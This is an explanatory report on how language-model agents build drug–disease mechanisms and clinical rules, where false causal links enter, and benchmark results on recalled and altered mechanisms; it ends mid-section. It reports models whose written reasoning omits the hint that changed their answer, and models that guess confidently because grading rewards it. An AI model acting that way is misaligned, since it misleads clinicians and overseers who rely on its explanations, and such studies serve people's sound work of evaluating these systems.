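# Risks of delegating causal reasoning in medicine to language-model agents: invented mechanisms and unvalidated clinical rules

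## What does it mean to hand causal reasoning in medicine to a language-model agent?

Causal reasoning in medicine means deciding what causes a disease and what a treatment would change. A doctor does it when choosing a drug for a patient, and a researcher does it when looking for a new use for an old drug. Doctors and researchers now hand parts of this work to large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and generate text in response. Some of these models operate as agents, which means they work through a task in several steps and use tools such as literature search, databases or code.

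Two outputs of this reasoning matter most for patients. A mechanism of action is the chain of causes and effects by which a drug acts on a disease. A clinical rule is an explicit if-then statement or score that turns patient data into a risk group or a recommended action. For example, the mechanism of the HIV drug abacavir explains how it slows the virus, but nobody could derive the rule for who may take the drug from that mechanism. Under the boxed warning, reproduced in sagreenxyz's *abacavir*, an anonymous drug-reference page, prescribers should screen patients for the gene variant HLA-B*57:01 before use because of the risk of hypersensitivity reactions.

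### A mechanism as a chain of signed links

Mohan and Karaletsos (2025), in *How Well Do LLMs Understand Drug Mechanisms?*, treat a mechanism as a series of interactions that runs from the drug to the disease. Each causal link is a claim that a change in A raises or lowers B, so it has a plus or minus sign. Their worked example, abacavir, comes from DrugMechDB, a database of curated mechanisms for 4,664 drug–disease pairs. The abacavir entry, hosted by Su Lab, has six steps. The signs in the right-hand column follow from the entry's wording.

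| Step | Link | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Abacavir produces carbovir triphosphate | + |
| 2 | Carbovir triphosphate decreases the activity of reverse transcriptase | − |
| 3 | Reverse transcriptase promotes the copying of viral RNA into DNA | + |
| 4 | That copying rises and falls with replication of the viral genome | + |
| 5 | The replication takes place in HIV-1 | none |
| 6 | HIV-1 causes HIV infection | + |

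Enzymes in the patient's cells convert abacavir into carbovir triphosphate, which is chemically similar to one of the building blocks of DNA. According to DrugBank, a reference database of medicines, carbovir triphosphate inhibits reverse transcriptase, the enzyme HIV needs to copy itself, partly by competing with that building block in the reaction.

The sign of the whole chain is the product of the signs of its steps. This chain has one minus, so the product is a minus, meaning that more abacavir leads to less infection. If step 2 had the opposite sign, the product would be a plus and the drug would make the infection worse. If step 2 did not hold at all, the drug would have no effect by this route. Mohan and Karaletsos build their test questions by adding, deleting or inverting single links. A chain with five correct links and one inverted link gives the wrong overall sign, so it can support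 giving a drug that a doctor should withhold.

The notation has limits. Step 5 describes where something happens and has no sign, and step 4 reports a correlation. None of the 66 labels that DrugMechDB uses for its links has a formal definition. The signs also show only whether abacavir increases or reduces the infection, not by how much at a dose that a patient can tolerate.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

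Causal claims differ in the evidence they need. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted them into three levels, which Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, illustrates with medical questions:

- **Association:** What does a symptom tell me about a disease? Pearl writes this as P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where we observe x.
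- **Intervention:** If I take aspirin, will it cure my headache? This is P(y | do(x)), the probability of y if we act to bring x about.
- **Counterfactual:** Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? This asks for the probability that things would have gone otherwise without the aspirin, given that the person did take it and the headache did stop.

Information from a lower level cannot settle a question at a higher one. For example, suppose that 1,000 patients have a disease, half of them mildly and half severely. Doctors give a drug to 400 of the severe cases and 100 of the mild ones. The drug raises the recovery rate by ten points in both groups, from 80% to 90% in mild cases and from 40% to 50% in severe ones. Yet only 290 of the 500 treated patients recover (58%), against 360 of the 500 untreated (72%). Judged by the records alone, the drug seems to do harm because doctors gave it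 mostly to the sicker patients.

Pearl's framework gives the correction. If severity, Z, is the only thing that affects both treatment X and recovery Y, then

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z), summed over the values z of Z.

In the example, the formula gives 70% recovery if everyone takes the drug and 60% if nobody does. But it holds only if severity is the only common cause, and Pearl points out that the data in such a case can neither confirm nor refute that assumption. It has to come from knowledge of the disease. If an agent supplies it, the data can't be used to check whether the agent is right.

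A randomised trial answers intervention questions more directly, because chance rather than the doctor's judgement determines who gets the drug. Even a trial cannot answer the counterfactual question about one patient, because nobody can rerun that patient's illness without the treatment. Answering it also requires a model of how the causes work. Researchers who test language models often use "counterfactual" more widely, for any question about what would follow if one fact were changed. The altered drug mechanisms of Mohan and Karaletsos are counterfactuals in this wider sense.

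Where a language model stands on this ladder is disputed. Bazgir, Habibdoust Lafmajani and Zhang (2025), in *Beyond Correlation*, argue that such models mainly learn correlations, though they grant that the models are good at inferring which of two variables causes the other from the variables' names. A model can also repeat the result of a trial it has read about. But Pearl's levels imply that a well-formed causal sentence is not evidence that its claim is true, so somebody has to trace the claim back to an experiment or to an argument that can stand in for one. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for making agents' reasoning auditable, uses the levels for this purpose by sorting causal claims by level and setting separate requirements for each.

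### From finding evidence to acting on a conclusion

*Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 557 studies and counted a system as an agent only if it pursued a goal over several steps and had at least one further feature, such as planning, the use of tools or code, memory between steps, or revision in response to feedback. By this definition, a language model that answers a medical question in one step, from its training alone, is not an agent. If asked whether the HIV drug abacavir might work against another virus, an agent could split the question into parts, search the literature for each, look up the relevant enzymes in a database, draft a chain of causal links and then revise it. Most of the studies tested their systems on public benchmarks, simulations or old records, and few tested them in routine care.

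How much causal reasoning a person hands over depends on who judges the result. In the most limited form, the agent finds trials or guideline passages, and the doctor or researcher reasons from them. An agent can also propose a mechanism or a rule, which a person judges before anyone acts on it. Delegation is complete when somebody acts on the agent's conclusion without judging it separately. That can happen by design, when software turns the conclusion directly into an order, or by habit, when a busy clinician accepts it without checking it.

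In practice, people move gradually from one degree of delegation to the next. A doctor named Long told The New York Times in 2026 that he had started by using one AI tool for factual questions and now regarded it as "a consultant, a thought partner". Judging a proposal also requires checking the reasoning behind its conclusion. Sim and Chen (2025), in *Critique of impure reason*, distinguish the outcome of reasoning from the logic that leads to it, and found that most work on medical language models measures only the outcome. A reviewer who sees a correct answer may not notice that it rests on a false link, which may lead to a wrong answer in the next case.

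Bazgir and colleagues, who favour building causal agents for medicine, want a person in the loop, explicit permission for high-stakes actions and a record that others can audit. People are also arguing publicly about how far doctors should defer to such systems. Littrell (2026), in *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*, reported that the American Medical Association and five specialty societies objected to descriptions of AI as smarter than physicians, a day after the US health secretary praised AI second opinions.

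### Two routes to the patient

An agent's output can reach patients through drug research. Bazgir and colleagues describe agents that scan the literature for possible causes of a disease, test them against genetic data and pick out genes that a drug might target. A new drug based on this output would have to pass laboratory experiments and clinical trials before it was sold, so there are several chances to catch a false mechanism before it harms patients. Failed research still wastes money and years, and trial volunteers may take a drug that there was never good reason to expect to work. If the agent instead proposes a new use for a drug already on the market, a doctor can often prescribe it for that use without waiting for a trial.

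The other route is direct. A clinician asks the agent what to do for a patient and follows the answer, or a hospital builds the agent's rule into its software. Here the only safeguard may be the clinician's judgement. A bad rule can affect more patients than a bad answer, because it applies to everyone who meets its conditions until somebody notices the error.

### How widely clinicians use these tools

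Many clinicians already use the direct route. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) describes a study of OpenEvidence, a US platform that answers clinicians' questions with citations to the medical literature. The study, published in *JAMA* on 15 October 2026, covered use from January 2024 to June 2026. In that time, 952,008 verified clinicians, including 556,200 physicians, asked the platform about 271 million questions. The number of clinicians active in a given month grew from 355 to 703,265.

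Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that 51.9% of queries were about clinical decisions. Treatment and management made up about a third of physicians' questions, and diagnosis fewer than one in seven. "What should I give this patient?" is an intervention question in Pearl's sense, so answering it takes causal reasoning. Many clinicians also ask about fields other than their own. Nonalgorithmic reports that the share of such questions ranges from 35% in the lowest specialty to 88% in emergency medicine. Clinicians are least able to judge a proposed mechanism outside their own field, so their review of a proposal makes the least difference there.

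The study measured use, but not the accuracy of the answers or the effect on patients. *OpenEvidence* (2026), an article on the French-language site iamedicale, notes that three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence and that *JAMA*'s publisher licenses content to the platform. It also relays the accompanying editorial's warning that a citation does not guarantee that the tool has read the source correctly or that the source applies to the patient.

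Other figures support this, though they measure different things. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) questioned 1,692 physicians in January and February. Of those who answered the question about their practice, 72% used AI for at least one purpose. The survey's headline figure of 81% also includes physicians who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024. Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis.

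MedBound Times' *OpenEvidence Milestone* relays OpenEvidence's claims that it handled one million consultations in a single day and that most practising US physicians use the product daily. The *JAMA* figures make the claim about daily use doubtful. If physicians made up the same share of users in June 2026 as over the whole period, about 410,000 of the country's roughly one million physicians used the platform at least once that month.

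Not all of this use involves an agent. A standard OpenEvidence query returns a cited summary within seconds. The platform's agent mode, DeepConsult, launched in July 2025. According to datadrivenmed's *OpenEvidence Assessment*, it compares hundreds of studies in parallel, uses about a hundred times the computing power of a standard query and is free for verified US clinicians. Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026), which summarizes NBC News reporting, explains that advertising from drug and device companies pays for the core product. Some health systems have set limits. MaineHealth, for example, restricts the patient data its doctors may enter.

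Testing has not kept up with this growth. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) observe in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* that physicians put millions of clinical questions to AI tools each week, while evaluators have mostly relied on hypothetical or exam-style questions. The counts of users and queries also do not measure how often a clinician acts on an answer without weighing it first.

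### False mechanisms and untested rules

An invented mechanism, which some researchers call a hallucinated mechanism, is a causal link or chain that a model presents as fact without adequate evidence. It may involve an interaction that nobody has observed, or a real interaction with the wrong sign. Calling a claim unsupported is a weaker criticism, because it means only that the sources or database someone checked do not back the claim, which may still be true. For example, Mohan and Karaletsos found that a model had justified its answer by citing additional pathways from a drug to a disease that were not in DrugMechDB, but a web search confirmed that they existed.

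A rule can be untested even if the mechanism behind it is true. Suppose an agent reasons, correctly, that abacavir works only after the patient's cells have converted it, then writes a rule to choose another drug if a blood test for one of the converting enzymes falls below a certain value. The argument and its citations may all be correct, but nobody has measured whether patients below that value do worse on abacavir or would do better on the alternative, and only patient data can show this. Conversely, a risk score can predict well even if nobody knows why or the explanation given for it is wrong.

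## How does an agent build a path from disease to drug, and where do false links enter?

An agent looking for a drug to treat a disease usually follows seven steps. It names the disease process, retrieves papers and database entries, extracts causal links from them, joins the links into a chain, proposes a drug that acts on the chain, has other agents criticise the proposal, and writes an explanation. Errors can enter at every step, and the agent often builds on them in later steps without checking.

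Four published systems show how agents build a path from disease to drug. PharmaSwarm is meant to cover the whole route (Song, Trotter and Chen, 2025, *LLM Agent Swarm for Hypothesis-Driven Drug Discovery*). MoAgent works backwards from a drug's effects on cells to infer which proteins the drug acts on (Kim, Moon and colleagues, *MoAgent*). ChatDRex lets a doctor or researcher search a biological network for existing drugs by typing questions (Süwer, Bagemihl and colleagues, 2025, *Conversational No-code, Multi-agentic Disease Module Identification and Drug Repurposing Prediction with ChatDRex*). MRAgent uses genetic data to test whether a risk factor causes a disease (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2025, *MRAgent*).

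The table lists the main errors, with made-up examples based on the HIV drug abacavir.

| Error | Where it often enters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Association read as cause | Naming the disease process | A blood protein rises in people with HIV, so the agent treats the protein as a cause of the infection |
| A link recalled but never observed | Extracting links | "Abacavir also blocks HIV's integrase enzyme", with no experiment behind it |
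| A reversed sign | Extracting links | "Carbovir triphosphate increases the activity of reverse transcriptase" |
| A result moved from cell or mouse to patient | Joining links | A dose that stops the virus in a dish becomes a claim about patients, whose blood never reaches that concentration |
| True links joined where they do not connect | Joining links | One type of cell converts the drug into its active form, but the virus is multiplying in another type that does not |
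| A real citation that does not support the claim | Writing the explanation | A paper on how the body absorbs abacavir, offered as proof of its effect on reverse transcriptase |

### Naming the disease process

ChatDRex starts from genes that its database already connects with the disease. For Huntington's disease, the main one is *HTT*. An algorithm then adds genes that have unusually many connections to the starting set. In an example on colorectal cancer, the system began with a curated set that included *POLE* and *POLD1*, which help copy and repair DNA, and produced a ranked list of 20 candidate genes.

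PharmaSwarm's Terrain2Drug agent starts from patients' tissue instead. Its candidate drug targets are genes whose activity differs strongly between patients and healthy controls and which have many connections in a network of interacting proteins. But a gene may be more active in patients because the disease switched it on. Blocking it would then not treat the cause, and might remove part of the body's defence. For example, people with more C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, in their blood have more heart disease, but *Genetic epidemiology and Mendelian randomization for informing disease therapeutics* lists it among the factors for which genetic studies found no causal effect.

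Recent models still make this mistake. In *DrugTargetWorld*, Margolis, Schmiedmayer and colleagues (2026) generated 20 artificial biobanks, each with genetic data, protein levels and health records for 54,000 simulated people. They had written the causes into the simulation, so they could check an agent's answers exactly. They gave the 2,941 proteins anonymous labels so that agents could not rely on what they had read about them. Some proteins looked causal but did not cause the disease. In one design, body mass index raised both the protein's level and the severity of the disease; in another, the disease raised the protein's level.

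The two best of the nine agents, Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, found 64% of the true causes on average. No agent could reliably tell the misleading proteins from the real causes, even though the instructions named the kinds of bias to look for. The agents could run most of the individual analyses but had more trouble deciding what conclusions the combined results supported.

### Mendelian randomisation as a test of cause

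Mendelian randomisation addresses this problem by using inheritance as a substitute for a trial. Chance determines which of a parent's two copies of a gene a child receives. If one variant of a gene slightly raises blood pressure, people who carry it are a little like trial participants randomly assigned to higher blood pressure. If carriers also have more heart disease, blood pressure is probably a cause of it. Heart disease cannot have changed the variant they were born with, and habits such as smoking should be about equally common in carriers and non-carriers.

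The simplest estimate is a ratio:

effect of the exposure on the outcome = (effect of the variant on the outcome) / (effect of the variant on the exposure).

If carriers of a genetic variant have blood pressure 2 mmHg higher than non-carriers and a heart disease risk 0.4 percentage points higher, the estimated effect is 0.2 percentage points of risk per mmHg. In practice, researchers combine many variants.

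The method assumes that the variant affects the exposure, has no connection with other causes of the outcome, and affects the outcome only through the exposure. The last assumption often fails, because many genes do more than one thing. Suppose that 0.3 of the 0.4 points in the example came from the same variant's effect on blood clotting. The true effect of blood pressure would then be 0.05 points per mmHg, and the ratio would overstate it fourfold. Researchers can test whether a variant affects the exposure, but they can only partly test the other two assumptions.

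MRAgent automates this kind of study. The software's listing, MRAgent Team's *LLM-powered automated Mendelian Randomization for causal discovery in biomedical research*, describes nine steps. Given a disease, the agent collects papers from the PubMed database, 100 by default, and has a language model extract pairs of a possible risk factor and an outcome. It checks whether anyone has already studied each pair by this method, adds medical synonyms, and looks for suitable genetic datasets, from which the language model chooses. Standard statistical software then does the calculation, and the language model writes an interpretation for the final report.

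Those choices can change the conclusion. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *MR-MAS*, compared MRAgent with their own competing system on ten pairs for which a causal effect was implausible, unsupported or believed absent, such as HDL cholesterol and stroke. MRAgent reported three definite causal effects and MR-MAS reported none. The researchers then ran the three positive cases through MR-MAS using the data that MRAgent had prepared. Two came out positive there too, so the choice and preparation of the data explained the difference in those cases. In the third, the two systems drew different conclusions from the same data.

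In the same study, Wei and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of LDL cholesterol on stroke with any of the five statistical methods they applied, although researchers regard LDL cholesterol as a cause of stroke. The result can also depend heavily on the choice of method. Four methods showed that more body fat raises the risk of type 2 diabetes, while the fifth gave an estimate with the opposite sign that was well within the range of chance. An agent that reported only the fifth estimate would get the direction of the effect wrong.

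Automation also makes it easy to run many such studies. *Mendelian Randomisation* reports that more than 15,000 articles had used or described the method by February 2025, and *Methodological challenges, solution pathways, and future priorities in Mendelian randomization research* warns against treating the spread of newer variants as a sign that the method's estimates have become more reliable. Even a correct result shows only that a risk factor contributes to a disease, usually through small, lifelong differences in that factor. It does not show whether a drug can change the factor enough to help a patient who is already ill.

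### Extracting causal links

The agent now has to turn documents into signed causal links. PharmaSwarm's Paper2Drug agent prompts a general-purpose model, such as GPT-4 or Gemini, to find drugs and targets that appear together in a paper. It also prompts the model for "implicit mechanistic clues", such as an experiment in which a treatment reversed the signs of a disease. These clues can lead to discoveries, but the model has to infer what the paper leaves unstated, and it may infer a link that nobody has observed.

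A model that retrieves papers can still draw on what it learned in training. A sentence recalled from memory can appear next to one taken from a retrieved paper, and both read the same. In MoAgent, Kim and colleagues guarded against this by hiding the drug's name and structure from the model so that it could not recall the answer. Once MoAgent has confirmed one target, it deliberately uses the model's general knowledge to suggest related proteins, which must pass the same checks as the original candidates.

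A model can easily get the sign of a link wrong, confusing an increase with a decrease, because biologists often learn what a gene does by removing it. If mice without a gene develop smaller tumours, the gene promotes tumours, and a drug should block it. If the gene's product normally suppresses a second protein, the drug will raise the level of that protein. A sentence about "loss of an inhibitor" contains two reversals, and a model that misses one will link the right two things but get the effect backwards.

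Some databases omit the sign of a link altogether. ChatDRex ranks drugs mainly by how close their targets lie to the disease genes in a network, and closeness does not show whether a drug would help or harm. In the colorectal cancer example, the system listed the compounds recorded as interacting with *POLE*. Some inherited variants of this gene raise the risk of colorectal cancer because they weaken its enzyme's ability to correct copying errors in DNA. A compound that blocks the enzyme would not restore that ability. Süwer and colleagues present the example as a way to generate hypotheses and treat its statistical results as only suggestive.

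### Joining links into a chain

Every link comes from an experiment in a specific type of cell, animal or person, at a specific dose and over a specific period. An agent tends to lose these details when it reduces the finding to "A raises B". Two links that both involve B then seem to fit together, even if one came from mouse liver and the other from human nerve cells.

Kim and colleagues tested MoAgent on gene activity from a single line of breast cancer cells, measured 24 hours after exposure to each drug at 10 micromolar. They chose these conditions to make the comparison fair, and they leave other cells, doses and times to future work. A drug may never reach that concentration in a patient's tumour. At high concentrations, many drugs also act on proteins they hardly affect at a normal dose.

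Kim and colleagues describe another difficulty that arises in working backwards from gene activity. If several proteins act one after another in the same pathway, blocking any of them can change gene activity in much the same way. The observed pattern then fits several causal chains, and only further evidence can show which one the drug sets off.

PharmaSwarm checks a proposed target by searching a knowledge graph (a database of entities joined by labelled relations) for a path of several links from the target to the disease. Such a path shows that each link is on record, but not that the links occur together in one patient. A large graph may also contain short paths between many unrelated drugs and diseases.

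### How errors add up

Small error rates matter more in a chain than in a single claim. Suppose that a chain has five links and that each is right with probability 0.9. If the errors are independent, the whole chain is right with probability

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

If an agent is right about each link 90% of the time and its errors are independent, about four in ten five-link chains will contain at least one false link. To get the whole chain right 90% of the time, it would need to be right about each link about 98% of the time.

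The agent's conclusion is right more often than its chain. Suppose that every link is real and the only possible errors are reversed signs. Two reversals cancel each other, because the signs multiply. The predicted direction is therefore right whenever the number of reversals is even, which happens with probability

(1 + 0.8⁵) / 2 ≈ 0.66.

The 0.8 is the probability that a sign is right minus the probability that it is wrong, 0.9 − 0.1. The predicted direction is right in 66% of cases. In 59% of cases the chain has no errors, and in about 7% two or four errors cancel. About one in nine correct predictions therefore rests on a false mechanism, and a test that scores only the final answer would still count it as a success.

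A real agent's errors are unlikely to be independent. If the agent misunderstands one paper and takes three links from it, all three may be wrong together. With the same average accuracy per link, clustered errors leave more chains entirely correct, up to 90% if the links in a chain are always all right or all wrong, but the wrong chains contain more false links each. The 59% therefore illustrates how errors add up and isn't an estimate for any particular system.

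### Proposing a drug and criticising the proposal

Once it has a chain, the agent looks for a drug that acts on one of the links. It can also start with a drug and look for the chain afterwards. PharmaSwarm's Market2Drug agent follows regulators' notices, trial registries, financial news and posts on Twitter and Reddit to find drugs that are attracting attention. The system then searches the knowledge graph for a mechanism that connects the drug with the disease. The mechanism in the final report may be true, but the system found the drug for reasons unrelated to that mechanism.

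Other agents then criticise the proposal. In PharmaSwarm, a model called the Central Evaluator scores each proposal on its supporting data, the coherence of its mechanism, its novelty, its safety and how easily people can interpret it. It sends comments back to the proposing agents, which try again. Rewarding novelty makes sense in research, but it favours links that nobody has recorded, including invented ones.

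The evaluator also relies on imperfect simulations. In one example from Song and colleagues, the system predicted that a compound would bind to the protein HSP90-alpha with a strength of 6.83 on a logarithmic scale. The measured value was 6.05, so the system overestimated the strength of binding about sixfold. An error of that size could make an unrealistic dose look reasonable. PharmaSwarm also stores proposals that pass these simulated checks and uses them to adjust its models, so a false link that passes once could influence later searches. Song and colleagues plan to test the system in four stages, from reconstructing past discoveries to laboratory experiments and trials with expert users, but they report no results from these tests.

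MoAgent uses two critic agents to check each proposed target. One searches a database of cell signalling for a known route from the target to the changes seen in the cells. The other searches for laboratory measurements showing that the drug binds to the target. MoAgent accepts a target only if both agents find support, and discards it if no binding measurement exists. This check is stronger than asking a second model whether an argument sounds plausible, because the two agents consult different kinds of evidence.

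Kim and colleagues tested MoAgent on nine well-known cancer drugs, using OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. MoAgent worked from gene activity alone. On average, 53% of the targets it named for each drug were on record (its precision). It also found 49% of the recorded targets. A single agent with the same tools managed 11% and 28%, so dividing the work helped a great deal. Yet under the system's own rules, the wrong targets had also passed both checks. A drug can bind to a protein that can influence the observed genes, even if the drug changed those genes in some other way. Some of the "wrong" targets may also be real but missing from the databases.

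### Writing the explanation

The last step, putting the results into words, can introduce errors even if every earlier step was correct. Süwer and colleagues tested ChatDRex with gpt-oss:20b, a relatively small open model from OpenAI. For its three network tools, the system chose the right tool at least 99% of the time and passed on the results without rewriting them. A fourth tool measures whether a group of genes shares a biological function, and the model had to describe its statistics in words. Experts judged only 68% of these answers correct, although the underlying analysis was sound. A language model used as an automated judge accepted only 29%, so it would have been a poor substitute for the experts.

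Citations can go wrong at the same point. A search tool finds papers on the right subject, and the model attaches one to a sentence it has written. The paper may be real and relevant but not contain the claim. PharmaSwarm's Paper2Drug agent records the exact sentence from which it took each link, so a reader can check for such errors without searching the whole paper.

An agent can also find good evidence and use it badly. Feng, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Cascade*, gave 346 questions about proteins to an agent based on the model Intern-S1-Pro and examined the 141 that it failed. It answered 110 of these incorrectly and got stuck repeating the same tool calls in most of the others. In 68 of the 110, the agent had retrieved the correct evidence but failed to connect it properly to the answer. Another 36 involved a false fact. Checking only whether the agent consulted the right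 papers would therefore have missed the most common problem.

### Why models fill gaps

A language model learns to produce likely continuations of text. Pharmacology papers usually give a mechanism, so a likely continuation of "this drug works by" is a mechanism, whether or not anyone knows the real one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that some errors follow from the statistics of this training even if the text contains no mistakes. A model can infer a regular pattern, such as spelling, from many examples. It can't do this for an isolated fact that appears once or not at all, and much of what researchers know about rare diseases or new drugs consists of such facts.

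They also blame the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing which enzyme a drug inhibits. Guessing earns 0.2 points on average and abstaining earns none, so a model trained to score well learns to guess. If a wrong answer lost three points, the same guess would average −2.2 points, and guessing would beat abstaining only when the model had more than a 75% chance of being right.

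*DrugTargetWorld* scores agents differently. Some of its artificial biobanks contain pairs of proteins that the available data cannot separate. An agent that recognises this can earn up to 17.5 of 25 points for the pair, but one that names a cause without testing it in a simulated experiment earns nothing, even if it is right. However, answering "unknown" for the direction in which a drug should act earns half the points, the same as a random guess earns on average, so that part of the score does not discourage guessing.

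The design of an agent can add to the pressure. PharmaSwarm ends by ranking targets and compounds, so something comes first even if none of the candidates is good. If no target passes its checks after three rounds, MoAgent instead returns a failure report that lists what it tried and why it rejected each idea.

### Why an explanation may not show how the answer was reached

A model's written explanation of its answer is more text from the same model and may leave out what influenced the answer, though people tend to read it as a record of how the model got there. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint led the model to change its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models date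 from early 2025 and the questions were not about drug mechanisms, so the figures may not carry over to current medical agents. But the experiment shows that reasoning can look complete while omitting the deciding factor. In drug research, that factor could be a user's remark about which drug they hope will work.

More recently, Feng and colleagues found a related gap between answers and reasoning in scientific agents. They had ten models answer biomedical questions using literature and web search, and graded the models' intermediate claims as supported, unverifiable or refuted. Claims about concepts with many connections got more weight because errors there can spread further. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-mini both answered about 59% of the protein questions correctly, but DeepSeek's intermediate claims had a weighted error score of 0.36, compared with 0.27 for GPT-5.4-mini. Across the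 models, accuracy was only weakly related to the soundness of the intermediate claims. The grading checked whether these written claims were true but did not test whether they produced the answer.

In their smaller experiment, Feng and colleagues took 141 failures, replaced false claims in the agent's reasoning with correct ones, and restarted the agent from that point. It then reached the right answer in 65 cases, or 46%. Among wrong answers that stemmed from a false fact, the share was 36%. In the remaining cases, the agent may have made other errors that the correction missed, or its answer may not have depended much on the corrected claim. A reviewer who fixes a false link in an agent's explanation therefore cannot assume that the conclusion is now right. The agent has to run again from the corrected link, and someone has to check the new chain.

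## How often do language models get drug mechanisms wrong?

The error rate depends mostly on the task. Mohan and Karaletsos asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, about drugs that do not treat a given disease, and it correctly offered no mechanism in 97 to 98% of cases. When they added one made-up fact that linked a drug to a disease through a chain with the wrong sign, GPT-4o described a mechanism in 56% of cases. The best of the four newer models they tested did so in 30%.

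Nearly all the models in this section date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures don't describe the strongest models of late 2026.

### Recalling known mechanisms

Mohan and Karaletsos first tested recall. They took 1,000 drug–disease pairs at random from DrugMechDB, the curated database behind the abacavir example, and asked GPT-4o for the mechanism that connects each pair. They also gave it 1,000 false pairs from PrimeKG, another biomedical database. In half of these, the disease is a reason not to give the drug. In the other half, the database records no direct relationship between the two.

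GPT-4o produced a mechanism for 85% of the true pairs when the question named only the disease, and for 90% when it also listed the proteins or other entities closest to the disease. These figures include wrong mechanisms, so the researchers also compared the steps with those in the database. When the question named only the disease, 37% of the intermediate entities matched. Many of the others may not be errors, because medical texts often skip steps or name a whole pathway where the database names one protein. Of the links the researchers could compare, about 90% ran in the same direction as in the database.

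These are established drugs, and many texts describe how they work. An agent looking for a new treatment instead has to work out what follows from a fact it has not seen before.

### Changing one link at a time

The main test does this by altering known mechanisms. Each question describes an interaction that doctors have supposedly observed in patients who have unusual symptoms and are taking an experimental drug. Drugs do change interactions in the body, so the story is believable, and a model is unlikely to have seen the answer during training. The 6,000 questions use three kinds of change:

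- An added link joins the mechanisms of two different drugs, so that the first drug should now treat the second drug's disease. In one example, a new link from the protein GABBR1 lets acamprosate, a drug for alcohol dependence, treat high blood pressure through a chain of five links. In the false versions, the new link has the opposite sign. A chain still runs from drug to disease, but the drug would not help and might do harm.
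- A deleted link removes a step without which the database has no path left from the drug to the disease. For abacavir, this could be the step in which carbovir triphosphate inhibits reverse transcriptase.
- An inverted link keeps the step but reverses its sign, so the drug either stops working or makes the disease worse.

For added links, the model had to describe a mechanism or report that there was none. For deleted and inverted links, it chose one of four answers: the change has no effect on the drug's action, blocks one of several mechanisms ("partially blocked"), blocks the action completely ("fully blocked"), or means that the drug could worsen the disease ("contra-indicated").

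The altered link sometimes starts at the drug and sometimes further along the chain. Questions about links further along are harder because they don't explain how the proteins they mention relate to the drug. Each question has two versions, one that requires the model to recall the normal mechanism from training and one that supplies it in the prompt.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for interior links, first from recall and then with the facts supplied. The first column of results covers only added links with the wrong sign, where the correct answer is that no mechanism exists.

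| Model | Added link, wrong sign | Deleted link | Inverted link |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 44 → 22 | 21 → 93 | 10 → 72 |
| o3-mini (January 2025) | 54 → 83 | 28 → 85 | 17 → 61 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 63 → 91 | 15 → 96 | 33 → 88 |
| o4-mini (April 2025) | 70 → 97 | 23 → 93 | 31 → 89 |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking (July 2025) | 65 → 92 | 26 → 84 | 56 → 84 |

### Chains that connect but do not treat

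When working from recall, the five models described a mechanism for 30 to 56% of the added interior links that had the wrong sign. Some of these mechanisms may be real and bypass the new link, since the models could use anything they knew. But when the prompt supplied the facts, the error rates of o3, o4-mini and Qwen3-4B fell below 10%, so real alternative mechanisms or poor recall probably explain most of these three models' errors from recall.

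GPT-4o, by contrast, accepted 78% of the wrong-sign chains when given the facts, more than it had from recall. The prompt set out both mechanisms, which made a path from drug to disease easy to see, and GPT-4o seems to have followed it without working out the combined sign. It handled signs better in simpler cases, rejecting 92% of the false chains when the new link started at the drug itself.

A model can also reach a correct verdict through an unexpected mechanism. In the true versions of these questions, where the added interior link did make the drug useful, the four newer models returned a mechanism in at least 86% of cases, but 21 to 29% of their mechanisms shared no intermediate step with the expected one. This never happened when the prompt supplied the facts.

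### Deleted links and the answer key

The models appear to do worst on deleted interior links. Answering from memory, they got 15 to 28% right, about what they would get by picking one of the four answers at random. When given the facts, they got 84 to 96% right.

Much of this gap comes from the answer key, which requires "fully blocked" because the deleted link cuts the only path in DrugMechDB. A model that works from memory has no information that the researchers treat this path as the only one. The average model answered "partially blocked" in 55% of its responses to deleted and inverted interior links. If Mohan and Karaletsos also accept that answer, the scores for deleted interior links rise to 64–85%.

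"Partially blocked" is sometimes the better answer. A drug often has one main target that affects the disease in several ways. If the drug no longer reaches the target, all of these effects stop, but if a later link fails, only one of them does. Where DrugMechDB lists a single route, the answer key marks "fully blocked" as correct even though the drug might still work by another route. Mohan and Karaletsos confirmed one such case by searching the web. The explanation also fits the models' scores on deleted links that start at the drug, where they got at least 88% right from recall.

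When the prompt supplies the mechanism, the model has reason to treat it as complete, so its answers match the answer key. The increase from 15–28% to 84–96% therefore reflects both better knowledge of the facts and agreement with the researchers about which facts are relevant.

However, the lenient score is too generous. A model can answer "partially blocked" without having the mechanism right, and random guessing would earn 50% under the lenient marking. Some of the arguments for that answer were also bad. The antibiotic ceftriaxone works by inhibiting a bacterial protein called PBP2. When o4-mini was told that the drug now increased the protein's activity, it argued that a higher dose might be needed to achieve the same inhibition, but a higher dose would activate the protein more. Mohan and Karaletsos conclude that the true scores lie somewhere between the strict and lenient scores, and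 that interior links would remain harder than links at the drug.

### Reversed signs and irrelevant proteins

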